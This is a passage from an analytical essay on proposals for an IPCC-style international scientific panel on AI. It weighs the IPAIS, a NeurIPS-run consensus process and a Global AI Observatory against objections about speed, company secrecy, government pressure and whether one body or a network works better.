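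Independence from commerce is the hardest aim to reconcile with the rest of the design. The panel would have relied on companies for evidence and for some of its experts, and any company could have stopped cooperating. Just as IPCC authors anticipate governments' objections, IPAIS authors would have had reason to be lenient with a company whose data they needed the following year. Such leniency would have been harder to detect than an open objection from a government delegation.

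### What the summary left open

Suleyman and colleagues left most of the decisions involved in setting up an institution for further discussion, listing long-term funding, broad international support, governance and protection from politicisation as open issues. Suleyman and Schmidt expected the panel to be cheap, but neither text specifies a sponsor, a budget, who would appoint the chair, who would settle disputes between authors, or how often "regularly" meant.

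The most important gap was that the "international membership" in the summary could mean either countries or individual scientists. If it meant scientists, a foundation could have started the panel within months, and Chinese researchers could perhaps have joined without their government. But ministers would have had little more reason to accept its findings than those of a good think tank. If it meant countries, the panel would have needed the kind of negotiation that took Canada and France two years, and their governments would have wanted a say over the text, which would have brought back the diplomats whom Suleyman and Schmidt wanted to keep out.

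### Companies assessing their own products

One objection is that Suleyman and Amodei were helping to design a body that would describe their own companies' products. Schmidt had a financial interest too. He was one of the lead investors in the US$1.3 billion round that Inflection AI (2023) announced in June, less than four months before the article, and Anthropic (2021) had named him as a participant in its US$124 million round. The Telegraph reported that Reid Hoffman, who had co-founded and invested in Inflection, backed the panel.

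Matheny was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trustees as financially disinterested. Cuéllar joined the trust in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), so his trusteeship has no bearing on what he signed in 2023.

Norman Lewis replied to the article within a week in *AI hysteria is out of control* (Lewis, 2023), an essay for the online magazine Spiked. He argued that AI experts were spreading alarm that would make governments depend on them. He thought the panel would move the debate into "the private corridors of Big Tech and government agencies". He mistook the panel for a regulator, but his point about who would control the debate does not depend on that.

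Others made the charge about AI policy in general. On the day the article appeared, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said that people calling for regulation wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. LeCun was not neutral either, since Meta competed with both Inflection and Anthropic. At the end of the Bletchley summit, *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit* (Perrigo, 2023) quoted Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group, who saw "a complete industry capture of this conversation".

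The summary addresses this only in part. It calls for analysis without commercial bias and funding that protects independence, and a panel that makes no rules cannot write them to favour anyone. But a company can also gain from a report. If the panel had found that the main danger came from models that anyone could download, for example, companies that kept their models private would have benefited from the government response. Suleyman and colleagues could have added a sentence denying companies a vote on the report, as Kohler and colleagues did in 2019. Suleyman knew about this risk, because he and Bremmer had warned governments in August to guard against capture.

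Still, its proponents' interests do not make the proposal wrong. People inside the companies knew better than most how little governments could see, and asking companies to disclose more is an unlikely way to favour them. In August, Suleyman and Bremmer had written that voluntary pledges, including one by Inflection, were no substitute for binding rules. That does not fit very well with the cynical view that the panel would have bought companies time, though the article did call for lawmakers to understand AI before "over-regulating" it.

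Lewis also wrote that AI with any agency of its own was "a million miles away". Three years later, companies sell AI agents that work for hours with little supervision, but his point about self-interest is still valid.

### The free-market objection

Free-market critics worried that the panel would lend authority to too much regulation. Jessica Melugin of the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), an American think tank, argued this in *Why creating an international body for AI is a bad idea*, a Fox News opinion piece published on 11 December 2023. Her colleague James Broughel had called the idea a "historic mistake" in CEI's *Ex Google CEO’s Call for UN Organization Focused on Artificial Intelligence*. Both disliked the IPCC itself, but some of Melugin's objections did not depend on its record.

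Melugin thought the panel would give foreign governments influence over American companies. China was racing the United States for supremacy in AI, and the European Union had fined American technology companies billions of dollars, including US$5.1 billion for Google in 2018. The proposal partly addresses her concern, because scientists would have run the panel and it could not have fined anyone. But the proposal left governance and membership open, so it did not rule out Chinese or EU influence. She also doubted that China would cooperate with the panel. China had backed the Bletchley report less than six weeks earlier, although doing so required very little of it.

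Her other argument in the Fox News piece, the "knowledge problem", was that no small group can take in everything that engineers, users and entrepreneurs collectively know, so markets handle a fast-moving technology better than planners or expert panels do. This is a stronger argument against planning than against the proposed panel, which would not have done any planning. Lawmakers were going to make decisions about AI anyway, and without a panel they would have had less knowledge to base them on.

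The knowledge problem does apply to one of the panel's tasks, estimating when AI would reach particular milestones. At an event in Washington on 28 November, Schmidt was asked when computers would begin to set their own objectives. He said that two years earlier the answer had been 20 years, and that his own was now five to ten, MeriTalk reported. A forecast that changes this quickly is a weak basis for a law, but it is also a reason to publish new forecasts often and to show how far experts disagree.

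Melugin was right that the proposal's supporters expected it to lead to regulation. Suleyman and Schmidt wrote that "effective, sensible AI regulation" would be built on the trust and knowledge they wanted the panel to supply. Speaking of senior engineers in the industry, Schmidt said at the November event, "we want regulation". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had told the Guardian in October that he wanted to start with something like the IPCC and "build up from there", as excerpted in OODA Loop's *AI risk must be treated as seriously as climate crisis*. But neither text committed the panel to particular findings, and an honest panel could also have weakened the case for a rule by reporting little evidence of the danger it was meant to address.

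### What became of the proposal

Suleyman and Schmidt had planned to present the panel at Bletchley Park, according to The Telegraph. Governments there backed the British report led by Bengio, and nobody set up the IPAIS. Schmidt still called for an international body of experts like the IPCC at the 28 November event hosted by Axios (2023), though he told the audience that Bletchley had given "the first taste of winning".

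The Carnegie Endowment, which had published the summary, soon published two papers that pointed in other directions. The first, in March 2024, found that the search for a single institution had faded because the problems and the actors were too varied for one body (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). The second, that August, recommended UN reports with deep involvement by member states, alongside a separate yearly report. This would give a larger role to governments, which the IPAIS would have kept at a distance. The second paper also noted that an emphasis on peer-reviewed research excludes companies' most current information, the problem that the bargain with companies was supposed to solve.

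Governments also got some of that information through testing. On the last day of the Bletchley summit, the UK government announced a plan for companies and governments to test the most capable models before and after release. Testing gives officials direct evidence, so they don't have to rely on a company's description of its own model. But it mainly informs the few governments that can do it, while the IPAIS was supposed to report to all governments.

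## What other designs did researchers put forward?

The IPAIS would have depended on companies choosing to share what they knew. Researchers had already published three other designs, one in May 2023 and two in July, when Suleyman and Schmidt announced the IPAIS. A fourth followed in 2025. Each was meant to fix a different weakness in the IPCC's method when applied to AI. The designs differ mainly in the evidence they would have used. Some of the proposed bodies would have summarised published research, as the IPCC does, but the most ambitious would also have collected its own data.

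### The Commission on Frontier AI

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described four possible institutions. Its eleven authors included Yoshua Bengio and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. One institution would set safety standards, another would spread access to advanced AI, a third would do safety research, and the fourth, an intergovernmental Commission on Frontier AI, would assess the science. Unlike Guterres's UN entity, this plan separated science from governance, so a government could have joined the Commission without joining the other three.

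The Commission's assessments could cover how AI might help poorer countries develop, how regulation affects innovation, who receives the benefits, and AI abilities with both peaceful and harmful uses. All regions would be represented in its main decision-making bodies, while scientists would dominate the working groups. It would have no power over states or companies. Ho and colleagues thought it was needed because some dangers might require international action before they appeared, and experts did not agree on where the technology was heading.

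They acknowledged that research on the risks of advanced AI was thin compared with the literature available to the IPCC, citing a recent climate report for which 234 scientists drew on 14,000 papers. They suggested that the Commission organise conferences, publish research agendas and begin with a "conceptual framework", as the UN's biodiversity panel had done, so that scattered researchers would use the same terms. The Commission would then have to assess some research that it had helped to create.

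The other difficulty was political. If the Commission copied the IPCC, governments would nominate its experts. Climate science is a mature discipline whose nominees share methods and settled results, which limits what a government can achieve through its choice of experts. Ho and colleagues pointed out that AI had no comparable discipline, so the same nomination rule could produce a more political panel. Wide representation might also make agreement harder to reach.

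They concluded that the aim was worthwhile in most circumstances but that the Commission might fail to build consensus, especially if it sought broad political representation. Faster and less formal advisory panels might suit the pace of the technology better. Four months later Britain commissioned Bengio to lead a report of roughly that kind.

### A conference that would form the consensus

AI researchers were already producing a large volume of work. NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, received more than 25,000 submissions for its 2025 meeting. Bommasani thought the missing step was agreement among scientists, and proposed that NeurIPS organise it.

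The existing options looked unsuitable. Bengio's report had taken 96 experts many months, so Bommasani wanted it to stick to summarising evidence. The summits changed with the politics of the countries attending. In 2023 the American vice president, Kamala Harris, had called for action on "the full spectrum of AI risk", but in 2025 her successor, J.D. Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety. The NeurIPS conference had a strong reputation, and more than 16,000 people had attended in person in 2024. NeurIPS's own researchers would do the work, and no government would choose the authors, set the scope or approve the text.

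Bommasani suggested three inexpensive pilots, which would also show whether the idea was worth pursuing:

- A standing working group would pursue agreement throughout the year and present its conclusions at a special session of the conference.
- A one-year track would invite papers that help to form a consensus, such as surveys of scientists' views or analyses of why studies conflict.
- The main programme would include a debate on a disputed question, and NeurIPS would survey researchers before and after the conference.

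The suggested topics are well chosen because laws already depended on them. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them with methods "reflecting the state of the art", but scientists had not agreed on which tests meet that standard. The Biden administration had required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some researchers defend such thresholds, while others consider computing power a poor guide to risk. Bommasani excluded broader political questions from the exercise, such as whether to regulate AI at all.

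One objection is that AI researchers disagree too much to reach consensus. Some expected AI to replace all human labour by 2027, while others saw it as an important but normal technology. Bommasani replied that people with such different expectations could still agree on better measurements, or on how to reduce a particular uncertainty. That is plausible for tests and thresholds. But Bommasani acknowledged, as Kohler and colleagues had, that consensus can exclude extreme possibilities, and noted that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. The process would therefore probably work worst on extreme risks, which had led political leaders to ask for a panel in 2023.

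Many NeurIPS members might also object that policy is outside the conference's scope. Bommasani answered that the conference already accepted policy papers and that its scope had grown many times since 1987.

A dispute in 2026 showed that a panel without governments would still have been subject to politics. On 23 March NeurIPS published a handbook that tied submissions to American sanctions, according to Caixin Global (2026). The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* named Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC among the companies that the rule effectively shut out. On 25 March the China Computer Federation called on Chinese researchers to stop submitting papers and to withhold academic services. In its *Statement* (2026) of 27 March, the China Association for Science and Technology ended its funding for scholars to attend that year's conference.

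The organisers soon corrected the policy. According to The Transmitter, they had linked to broader restrictions than the conference had to follow. They said they welcomed submissions from "all compliant institutions and individuals". But NeurIPS still has to obey American sanctions, and major Chinese scientific bodies had shown they would boycott it. If Chinese researchers had stayed away, a NeurIPS statement on a disputed question could hardly be taken as the view of the whole field.

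Bommasani thought the conference's reliance on industry for funding and some of its leadership posed a different threat to independence, but expected conflict-of-interest rules to contain it. There is little sign so far that NeurIPS has taken up the idea. In its October newsletter, NeurIPS (2026) listed seven items about the conference that opens in Sydney on 6 December, including tutorials and a journal track, but no consensus exercise. A small survey might not have made the list.

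### A panel for digital technology as a whole

In *Nature* in May 2023, Joseph Bak-Coleman, Zeynep Tufekci and four colleagues called for an intergovernmental panel on emerging information technologies that would represent the interests of UN member states. Their concern was that a summary of published research can mislead if companies influence what researchers publish. The Berkman Klein Center's *Create an IPCC-like body to harness benefits and combat harms* (2023) quotes their view that the panel could identify where companies' transparency was "not generating sufficient insight". The panel could then encourage new research and persuade regulators to require more openness and auditing.

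Two of the six returned to the idea two years later. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) called it an Intergovernmental Panel on Information Technology and proposed that it publish an independent consensus document on new research and press companies to share data with independent researchers. They compared the situation to one in which only oil and gas companies held the data on how fossil fuels affect the climate, and had good legal grounds for keeping it private.

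A company can distort the literature without committing fraud by publishing only its favourable studies, or by funding academics whose methods tend to suit it. It can also apply different standards to benefits and harms. Meta's researchers once reported benefits to wellbeing using a lenient test, which accepts a result if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 10% of the time. Joint studies of possible harms in the 2020 American election used a stricter test. In one of them, leaving the platform was associated with a 2.6% fall in votes for Trump. Chance alone would produce a result at least that large 1.5% of the time, well below the usual 5% limit, but this figure rose to 7.6% after a correction for testing many outcomes, and the researchers treated the result as not significant.

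The correction used in the election study is good practice. But someone writing a summary would find a benefit marked as established and a harm marked as unproven partly because the researchers had used different tests.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues wanted the panel to examine competing interests, both in the studies it used and among the scientists nominated to write for it. They had reason to think researchers under-report such interests. Meta had named more than a thousand people it had funded, but a search found only 472 publications in which independent academics acknowledged its funding. Because one figure counts people and the other counts publications, the gap is weak evidence of under-reporting at best.

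The panel would have covered social media and search engines as well as AI. This makes some sense, since the same companies often hold the data and researchers could apply what they learned from one product to another. But the panel would have needed experts on elections, teenage mental health and machine learning, and a minister with questions about the latest AI models would have had to compete for its time. Most of the evidence for the proposal also comes from social media. Outsiders cannot see what a platform shows to other people, whereas anyone can question a released chatbot. The comparison with social media holds better for unreleased models and for records of how people use AI.

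### The Global AI Observatory

In *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, Mulgan, Malone and colleagues went further and proposed a body that would gather much of the missing information itself. Geoff Mulgan is a professor of public policy at University College London, and his five co-authors included Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group. They argued that "much of the most important work is kept deliberately secret", so a body that waited for published papers would miss it. They also thought the IPCC was too slow. The Observatory would make quick assessments, draw on thousands of scientists and citizens, and focus its forecasts on technology likely to come into use within two or three years.

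The Observatory's members would include governments, scientific bodies and universities, and they would nominate the contributors, as in the IPCC. It would have six functions. The table separates the work that the Observatory could have done with public material from the work that would have required a law or a company's consent.

| Function | Possible with public material | Needs a law or consent |
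| --- | --- | --- |
| A database of incidents, in a standard format | Cases already known from the press, courts or audits | Failures that only a company has seen; details of training and testing |
| A registry of important AI systems | Names and stated purposes of systems on the market | Reliable figures for users and hours of use; access to the models |
| Shared facts about spending, location and uses | Published accounts and official statistics | Private investment and actual patterns of use |
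| Working groups on effects in areas such as jobs, education and health | Published research | Companies' records of how people use their products |
| Options for regulation, including model laws | Existing laws and studies of them | Little or nothing |
| A yearly report with forecasts | Surveys, trends and the results of the other functions | Plans and test results for unreleased models |

A standard format for the database matters even for known cases. Mulgan and Siddarth gave the example of Rotterdam's trouble with an algorithm used for welfare payments. If officials elsewhere record similar failures in the same format, a government can see whether its problem is local or common. Journalists' accounts rarely contain enough technical detail for this comparison.

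Offering model laws was the least wise of the six functions, and the Observatory would have lost little by leaving them out. Mulgan and colleagues wanted it to concentrate on facts and leave prescription to governments. Countries would have been free to ignore a model law, but writing one requires preferring some policies to others. The United States had objected to this kind of role in the negotiations over GPAI, and could have rejected the database along with the laws.

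### Why gathering data takes powers or consent

A body that summarises published research needs experts and money but no company's permission. Much of the Observatory's material would have come from companies' test results, which are often trade secrets, and their usage records, which contain customers' personal information. An outside body can get this material regularly only if a law requires companies to hand it over or they agree to share it, since leaks can fill only a few gaps.

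International bodies can seldom compel companies to act, so the Observatory would have had to rely on its member governments. The proposal for it was published by the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute separate from the Carnegie Endowment. The Council's *Soft Law in International AI Governance* acknowledged part of this problem, saying that the Observatory would benefit from a treaty, or at least a resolution, but could start through soft law, meaning non-binding measures. In its framework for AI governance, the Carnegie Council (2023) suggested housing the Observatory in an existing neutral organisation to save time. Either route could have produced an office, a website and a reporting form. But companies would have had to fill in the form only where a government required it by law, and such a law might not reach a developer that did no business in that country.

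The proposal for the Observatory is somewhat circular. Mulgan and colleagues presented the Observatory as necessary for more serious regulation, because governments cannot sensibly regulate what they do not understand. But it would itself have needed regulation that forced companies to disclose information. A duty to report could resolve this, since it is a modest kind of law and can come before stricter ones. The EU's Digital Services Act laid the groundwork for compulsory access to data for researchers, although Bak-Coleman and colleagues wrote in 2025 that its effectiveness "remains to be seen".

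When researchers need a company's consent to get data, the company sets the terms. Researchers who joined Social Science One, a data-sharing scheme with Facebook, waited almost two years for the data. They had already produced several papers when it emerged that nearly half of the users with identified political preferences were missing. There is no sign that Facebook left them out on purpose, but the researchers had no other source to check the figures against. In the later election studies, Meta had to approve every experimental design, and the project's independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission".

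AI developers also have commercial reasons to refuse. Ho and colleagues discussed these when they proposed their safety research institution, which would have needed access to advanced models. A visiting researcher might copy a model, train an imitation on its answers or learn how the developer had built it. Ho and colleagues suggested dividing up the sensitive information and restricting membership. Restricted membership would have been a poor fit for the Observatory, because Mulgan and colleagues wanted to win over the United States, China and India, among others. An American company would have hesitated to give its secrets to a body that included the Chinese government.

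Some kinds of access are easier to grant than others. Ho and colleagues noted that researchers can develop tests for dangerous abilities through the kind of interface customers use, without seeing a model's inner workings. The Observatory could have arranged such access to released models at little risk to their owners, but it would have learned nothing from it about past incidents or how people used the models.

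Mulgan and colleagues also suggested copying the US government's generous rewards for whistleblowers. Those rewards usually come out of the penalties that wrongdoers pay. The Observatory could not have fined anyone, so it would have needed another source of money. It would also have needed national laws to protect employees who had signed confidentiality agreements.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues' panel could summarise the published research and list the questions that nobody outside the companies could answer, naming the missing data and who held it. This is a less demanding approach that requires no one's consent. It would produce results only if regulators acted on the list, but they would at least know what to ask for.

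In September 2026, researchers still wanted an institution to collect data. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) saw a role for institutions that gather incident reports and usage data and use them to trigger a review of earlier risk estimates. They also wanted a trusted third party, independent of governments and industry, to help share information. Like the IPAIS, such a body could not require companies to report.

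## Is the climate panel a sound model for AI?

Five objections apply to nearly every proposal for a climate-style panel on AI: AI changes too fast, the evidence is thin, the panel could not make companies report, governments would press for mild findings, and one central body might do worse than several. Thin evidence and company secrecy would hamper any panel. The speed of change counts mainly against the IPCC's long cycle, and government pressure mainly against its line-by-line approval. A panel on AI could drop both procedures. The objection to a central body applies only to a panel meant to be the sole authority.

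The IPCC's standing is less secure, even in its own field, than its imitators tend to assume. Bremer and Wagner write in *A Model at its Limits* that the IPCC "arguably faces an identity crisis" after its sixth round of reports.

### Speed

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, publishes a widely used measure of how fast AI is improving. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs AI models on the same tasks. For each model, it then fits a curve relating the time a task takes people to the model's chance of completing it. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which that chance is 50%. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

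If that rate holds, time horizons grow by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) over t months. The table applies this formula to four periods, and its last column shows the result if the doubling time is 10% longer or shorter. In a pseudonymous reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though the horizons themselves were less reliable.

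| Period | Doublings | Growth | Growth if the doubling time is 10% off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two eight-week reviews of a draft | 1.0 | 2 times | 1.9 to 2.2 times |
| Six months | 1.7 | 3 times | 2.9 to 3.6 times |
| One year | 3.3 | 10 times | 8 to 13 times |
| Six years | 20 | 1 million times | 300,000 to 4.9 million times |

Over one year, a horizon of 27 hours would grow to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. That is a large change between two reports, but the second report could still describe it. Over six years, the horizon would grow at the same rate to about 28 million hours, or 14,000 years of full-time work for one person. Nobody could time a person on such a task, so the figure means very little as a forecast.

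There are other reasons not to treat it as one. A curve that eventually levels off looks exponential at first, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, so the data so far cannot show where growth might level off. Some tenfold increases are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Progress on software also does not carry over evenly to other work. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

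A six-year reporting process is poorly matched to the pace of AI. For a report due in December 2026, governments would have agreed the outline around the end of 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Even the measures of AI capability go out of date. METR published its first time horizons in March 2025, and by May 2026 it was warning that results above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

Supporters of a panel usually reply that it could publish short updates between its main reports. The IPCC already writes special reports, and Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests similar ones for AI, such as one on the extent of existential risk. It also recommends horizon scanning, which would alert governments to new dangers in real time, and a clearinghouse for current information about advanced civilian research.

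A panel could update its findings when new evidence appears, rather than on a fixed schedule. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* generally agreed that new evidence should prompt updates to models of particular risks. To apply this to its findings, a panel would record the assumptions behind each one, the evidence for them, and its confidence in them. When a company released a much more capable model, or someone documented a new kind of attack, the panel would check which assumptions had failed and revise only the findings that depended on them.

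The drawbacks are that somebody has to watch for such events all year and that each update gets less review than a full report. Governments also could not hold a week-long plenary over every update, so the authors would need the final say. The objection that panels are too slow therefore applies much more to line-by-line approval and long cycles than to panels in general.

Some subjects also change slowly enough to need less frequent reports. The effects of AI on employment, for example, may take years to show up clearly in national statistics. The Carnegie Endowment paper points to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on the ozone layer, which has three separate assessment panels. Under a similar arrangement for AI, one panel could report on what AI models can do every six months, and another on jobs every two or three years.

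Updates do not shorten the time it takes to create a panel. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, dates the start of the climate process to a 1980 meeting of scientists in Villach, Austria. The IPCC was created in 1988 and published its first report in 1990. States can shorten the assessment cycle once a panel exists, but any panel they have to negotiate will start late.

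### Thin and disputed evidence

Climate scientists had decades of shared measurements, whereas AI researchers have few and lack a widely accepted method of long-term forecasting. They often rely instead on surveys of experts, whose estimates of when AI will pass a given threshold can differ by decades or centuries.

The biggest difficulty is that nobody can check the most important estimates. An insurer can compare a model of flood risk with records of past floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and the near misses are poorly documented. Nobody can show that a model is right without testing it against events, but AI risk models are meant to assess the risk before a catastrophe happens.

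Data on smaller harms have gaps too. Cyberattacks are among the best-documented risks, but the common databases of software vulnerabilities do not usually record whether AI played a part, even when other sources confirm that it did. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that measuring how much AI helps attackers requires knowing what they achieve without it, which gets harder to observe as more of them use it. Eventually researchers may be able to find out only by recruiting people for an experiment.

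However, the IPCC was also founded before the science was settled. It concluded only in 1995, seven years after its founding, that "the balance of evidence" suggested a "discernible human influence" on the climate. If governments had waited for that conclusion before setting up a panel, they would not have had one during the years when they most needed help with the uncertainty.

A similar reply for AI is that a panel can be useful by showing where experts disagree and why. According to Bommasani, when IPCC authors cannot agree, they use standard terms, such as "likely", that correspond to set ranges of probability. They may also set out competing interpretations of the same evidence.

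A panel on AI could go further by comparing several models of the same risk. Suppose one team estimates the yearly damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks at $2 billion and another at $20 billion. A minister can do little with those estimates, but if both teams find that faster software repairs would prevent more damage than training staff to spot fake emails, the minister knows which to fund first. If the teams disagree on that too, the panel can find the assumption behind the disagreement, and researchers then know what to study next. Weather forecasters already combine models, and get better-calibrated forecasts by giving more weight to those that have predicted well. AI researchers cannot yet assign such weights for catastrophic risks, because there are no outcomes to score the models against.

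The same lack of outcomes weakens calibrated language. An author who calls an AI catastrophe "unlikely" is mostly reporting a judgement, and the official term can make that judgement look like a measurement. Modellers can also study only a few of the ways AI might cause harm, so many current methods may produce something closer to a minimum than a best estimate of the risk. A panel that published such a figure without explaining this would understate the risk, even if no government had asked it to.

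No procedure removes this problem, which also affects a think tank or a ministry working alone. But even agreement on what nobody knows would help officials who worry about doing too much as well as too little.

### Evidence that companies hold

Companies produced 51 notable AI models in 2023, and universities produced 15. The share of new AI PhDs who stayed in academia fell from 42% in 2011 to below 20% in 2022, when more than 70% went into industry. Even a panel that obtained all the data would therefore have trouble finding enough independent experts to interpret it.

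A METR study from November 2026 examined whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the study found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI itself probably accounted for most of the acceleration. A panel would want to cite this finding, but Anthropic redacted parts of the study, heavily according to Newsroom America, so the panel's reviewers could not have checked all the reasoning from the published version.

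Some replies would make it safer for companies to share information. Workshop participants favoured tiered disclosure, with general findings made public and detailed scenarios and figures shared with trusted technical bodies. They also suggested legal protection for anyone who reported a danger in good faith before a fix was ready. Their example of a trusted go-between was the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because companies hesitated to share safety data directly with regulators. Tiered disclosure would give a panel more information, but outside readers would be unable to check part of its reasoning.

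Another approach relies on national governments, which can pass laws that a panel cannot. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) describes an option in which governments collect and analyse most of the data within a common framework, and the UN collates their reports and asks follow-up questions. The World Health Organization does this for epidemics, and the International Atomic Energy Agency uses national self-assessments of nuclear risk. This approach is cheaper than building a large international staff, but the quality of the result depends on governments with little AI expertise, and on a few others that have a leading domestic AI company to protect.

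A panel can also loosen its rules about sources. The International AI Safety Report does not require its sources to be peer reviewed, according to Bommasani. Its authors judge a source by its originality, its impact and how openly it describes its methods and limitations. This lets them use recent company research that a strict peer-review rule would exclude, but it makes the report more dependent on their judgement.

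Company secrecy would be a problem for any AI panel, but copying the IPCC closely would make it slightly worse. The IPCC prefers peer-reviewed papers and publishes review comments, and both practices are hard to combine with confidential data.

### Pressure from governments

The workshop participants saw the appeal of the IPCC's structure, in which independent teams build the models and one body assesses them all. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* argues that the IPCC's reliance on consensus has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates of risk, and that its reports have tended to understate the pace of climate change. An AI panel could face similar pressure, since the leading developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to make their systems look safe.

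The evidence for this is limited to a short passage in a paper mostly about modelling, and the passage does not separate government pressure from other causes of caution. Scientists may lean towards mild estimates without prompting, because a false alarm can damage their reputation. Governments also negotiate only the summaries.

Still, the pressure may well be worse in AI. Most of the leading developers are in a few countries, above all the United States and China, and under a consensus rule either could block a sentence that might hurt them. The evidence is also thinner, so authors would find it harder to defend a disputed sentence by citing research. But governments would not always push for low estimates. A government might welcome a finding that a rival's models were dangerous, or that AI was destroying jobs in countries with no AI companies.

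Defenders of government involvement reply that findings are easier to ignore when governments had no part in producing them. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) recommended that a UN panel involve policymakers much as the IPCC does. It also proposed that the panel cover both the benefits and the risks of AI so that more states would take part, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals.

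The reply is right about government involvement but gives weaker support for line-by-line approval. Bommasani attributes the IPCC's credibility to an earlier stage, when governments help choose the experts and set the scope while the scientists remain independent. An AI panel could keep that stage and let its experts decide the final text. Delegates would no longer accept each sentence, but governments that approved the 1.5°C report in 2018 were soon resisting it anyway. That loss seems acceptable if it means no member can weaken the findings.

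Dropping government approval would not remove all political pressure, because governments that choose the authors and pay the staff can still favour cautious people or withhold money. A small specialist body would be better protected, but might struggle to win trust or get access to information. The workshop participants did not think any one arrangement was best, and suggested matching the body to the decision it has to inform.

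### One body or a network

The Brookings commentary *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) questions whether AI needs a central institution. Cameron Kerry, a former US government official, wrote it with three others, including Andrew Wyckoff, formerly of the OECD. They call efforts to consolidate international AI governance "premature" and prefer a "network of networks".

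Kerry and colleagues take as their model the internet, which has no central governing body. Data can take many routes, so a failure at one point does not stop the traffic. Similarly, if one AI initiative stalls or a government abandons it, others can carry on. Different groups of countries can work on the problems they agree on, and governments can see which efforts work. Kerry and colleagues accept that some efforts will duplicate others, but regard the duplication as a set of natural experiments. They also concede that the internet's loose structure helped harmful information to spread and left security and privacy to be fixed later.

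Most of their argument concerns governance, especially proposals for a regulator like the International Atomic Energy Agency. They count the planned UN scientific panel and the British-backed report among the existing parts of the network. So their argument is a reason not to expect one panel to do everything, but it isn't a reason to have no panel.

There is a fairly good case for assessing research through a network of groups rather than a single body. If two groups review the same research separately and reach the same conclusion, a minister has more reason to believe it. If they disagree, that may expose a mistake that a single body would have passed on to everyone. This matters most to countries with few AI researchers. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* warns that the panel's account of AI could become the only frame of reference for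 such countries. Their policies would then repeat any error or slanted definition, with few experts at home to question it.

But networks leave gaps. GPAI and the OECD worked on AI in parallel for years, and neither wrote a regular review of the science. Each could reasonably assume that its job was something else. The Carnegie Endowment paper broadly favours a network, but lists incoherence, gaps and redundancy among its drawbacks, along with "forum shopping", in which a dissatisfied government turns to a friendlier institution or sets up a rival.

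Forum shopping is a particular problem for science advice. A government that dislikes one report can cite another, and an official without technical training cannot easily tell which group did the better work. Bommasani argues that duplicate research projects usually do little harm, but that parallel attempts to state what a field believes can split it. Several bodies also need more experts than one body does, and they are likely to invite the same few specialists.

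Pouget, Dennis and colleagues proposed a UN report and a separate, faster report on extreme risks that would feed into the UN's work. Their plan falls between a single body and a loose network. They considered three hosts for the faster report, none of them an obvious choice: the OECD, a network of national AI safety institutes, and the International Science Council, a non-governmental body. The safety institutes already had some dealings with companies and could have brought the companies' evidence into the report, but few countries had an institute.

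Splitting the work this way makes gaps less likely because each body has a stated job. It also lets the faster group publish without waiting for a plenary. The two bodies would still need to agree on how to handle conflicting findings, because governments would otherwise quote whichever report suited them. They could require the UN report to explain any departure from the faster group's findings.

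## What did the UN advisory body recommend in 2024?

In September 2024, the UN advisory body recommended a single scientific panel. A month earlier, Pouget and colleagues had proposed dividing the assessment of AI between two reports. António Guterres had convened the body on 26 October 2023, the day Sunak announced his own panel. According to the UN, it had 39 members from 33 countries, selected from more than 2,000 nominations. Guterres chose them from government nominees and people who had answered a public call. All served as individuals, though several worked for AI companies. James Manyika, one of the two co-chairs, was a senior executive at Google, and Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer.

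The UN advisory body had a year to present options by the end of 2023 and, if it chose, detailed recommendations in August 2024. Its terms of reference allowed those recommendations to cover a new international agency for AI, so its members could have proposed something much larger than a panel.

### The interim report

The UN AI Advisory Body finished its first report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), in less than two months. The report sets out seven functions for international institutions, ranked by how much authority each needs, from scientific assessment (the least) to enforcement (the most). The members estimated that governments could set up the research functions in 6 to 12 months, but that monitoring and enforcement would take more than three years.

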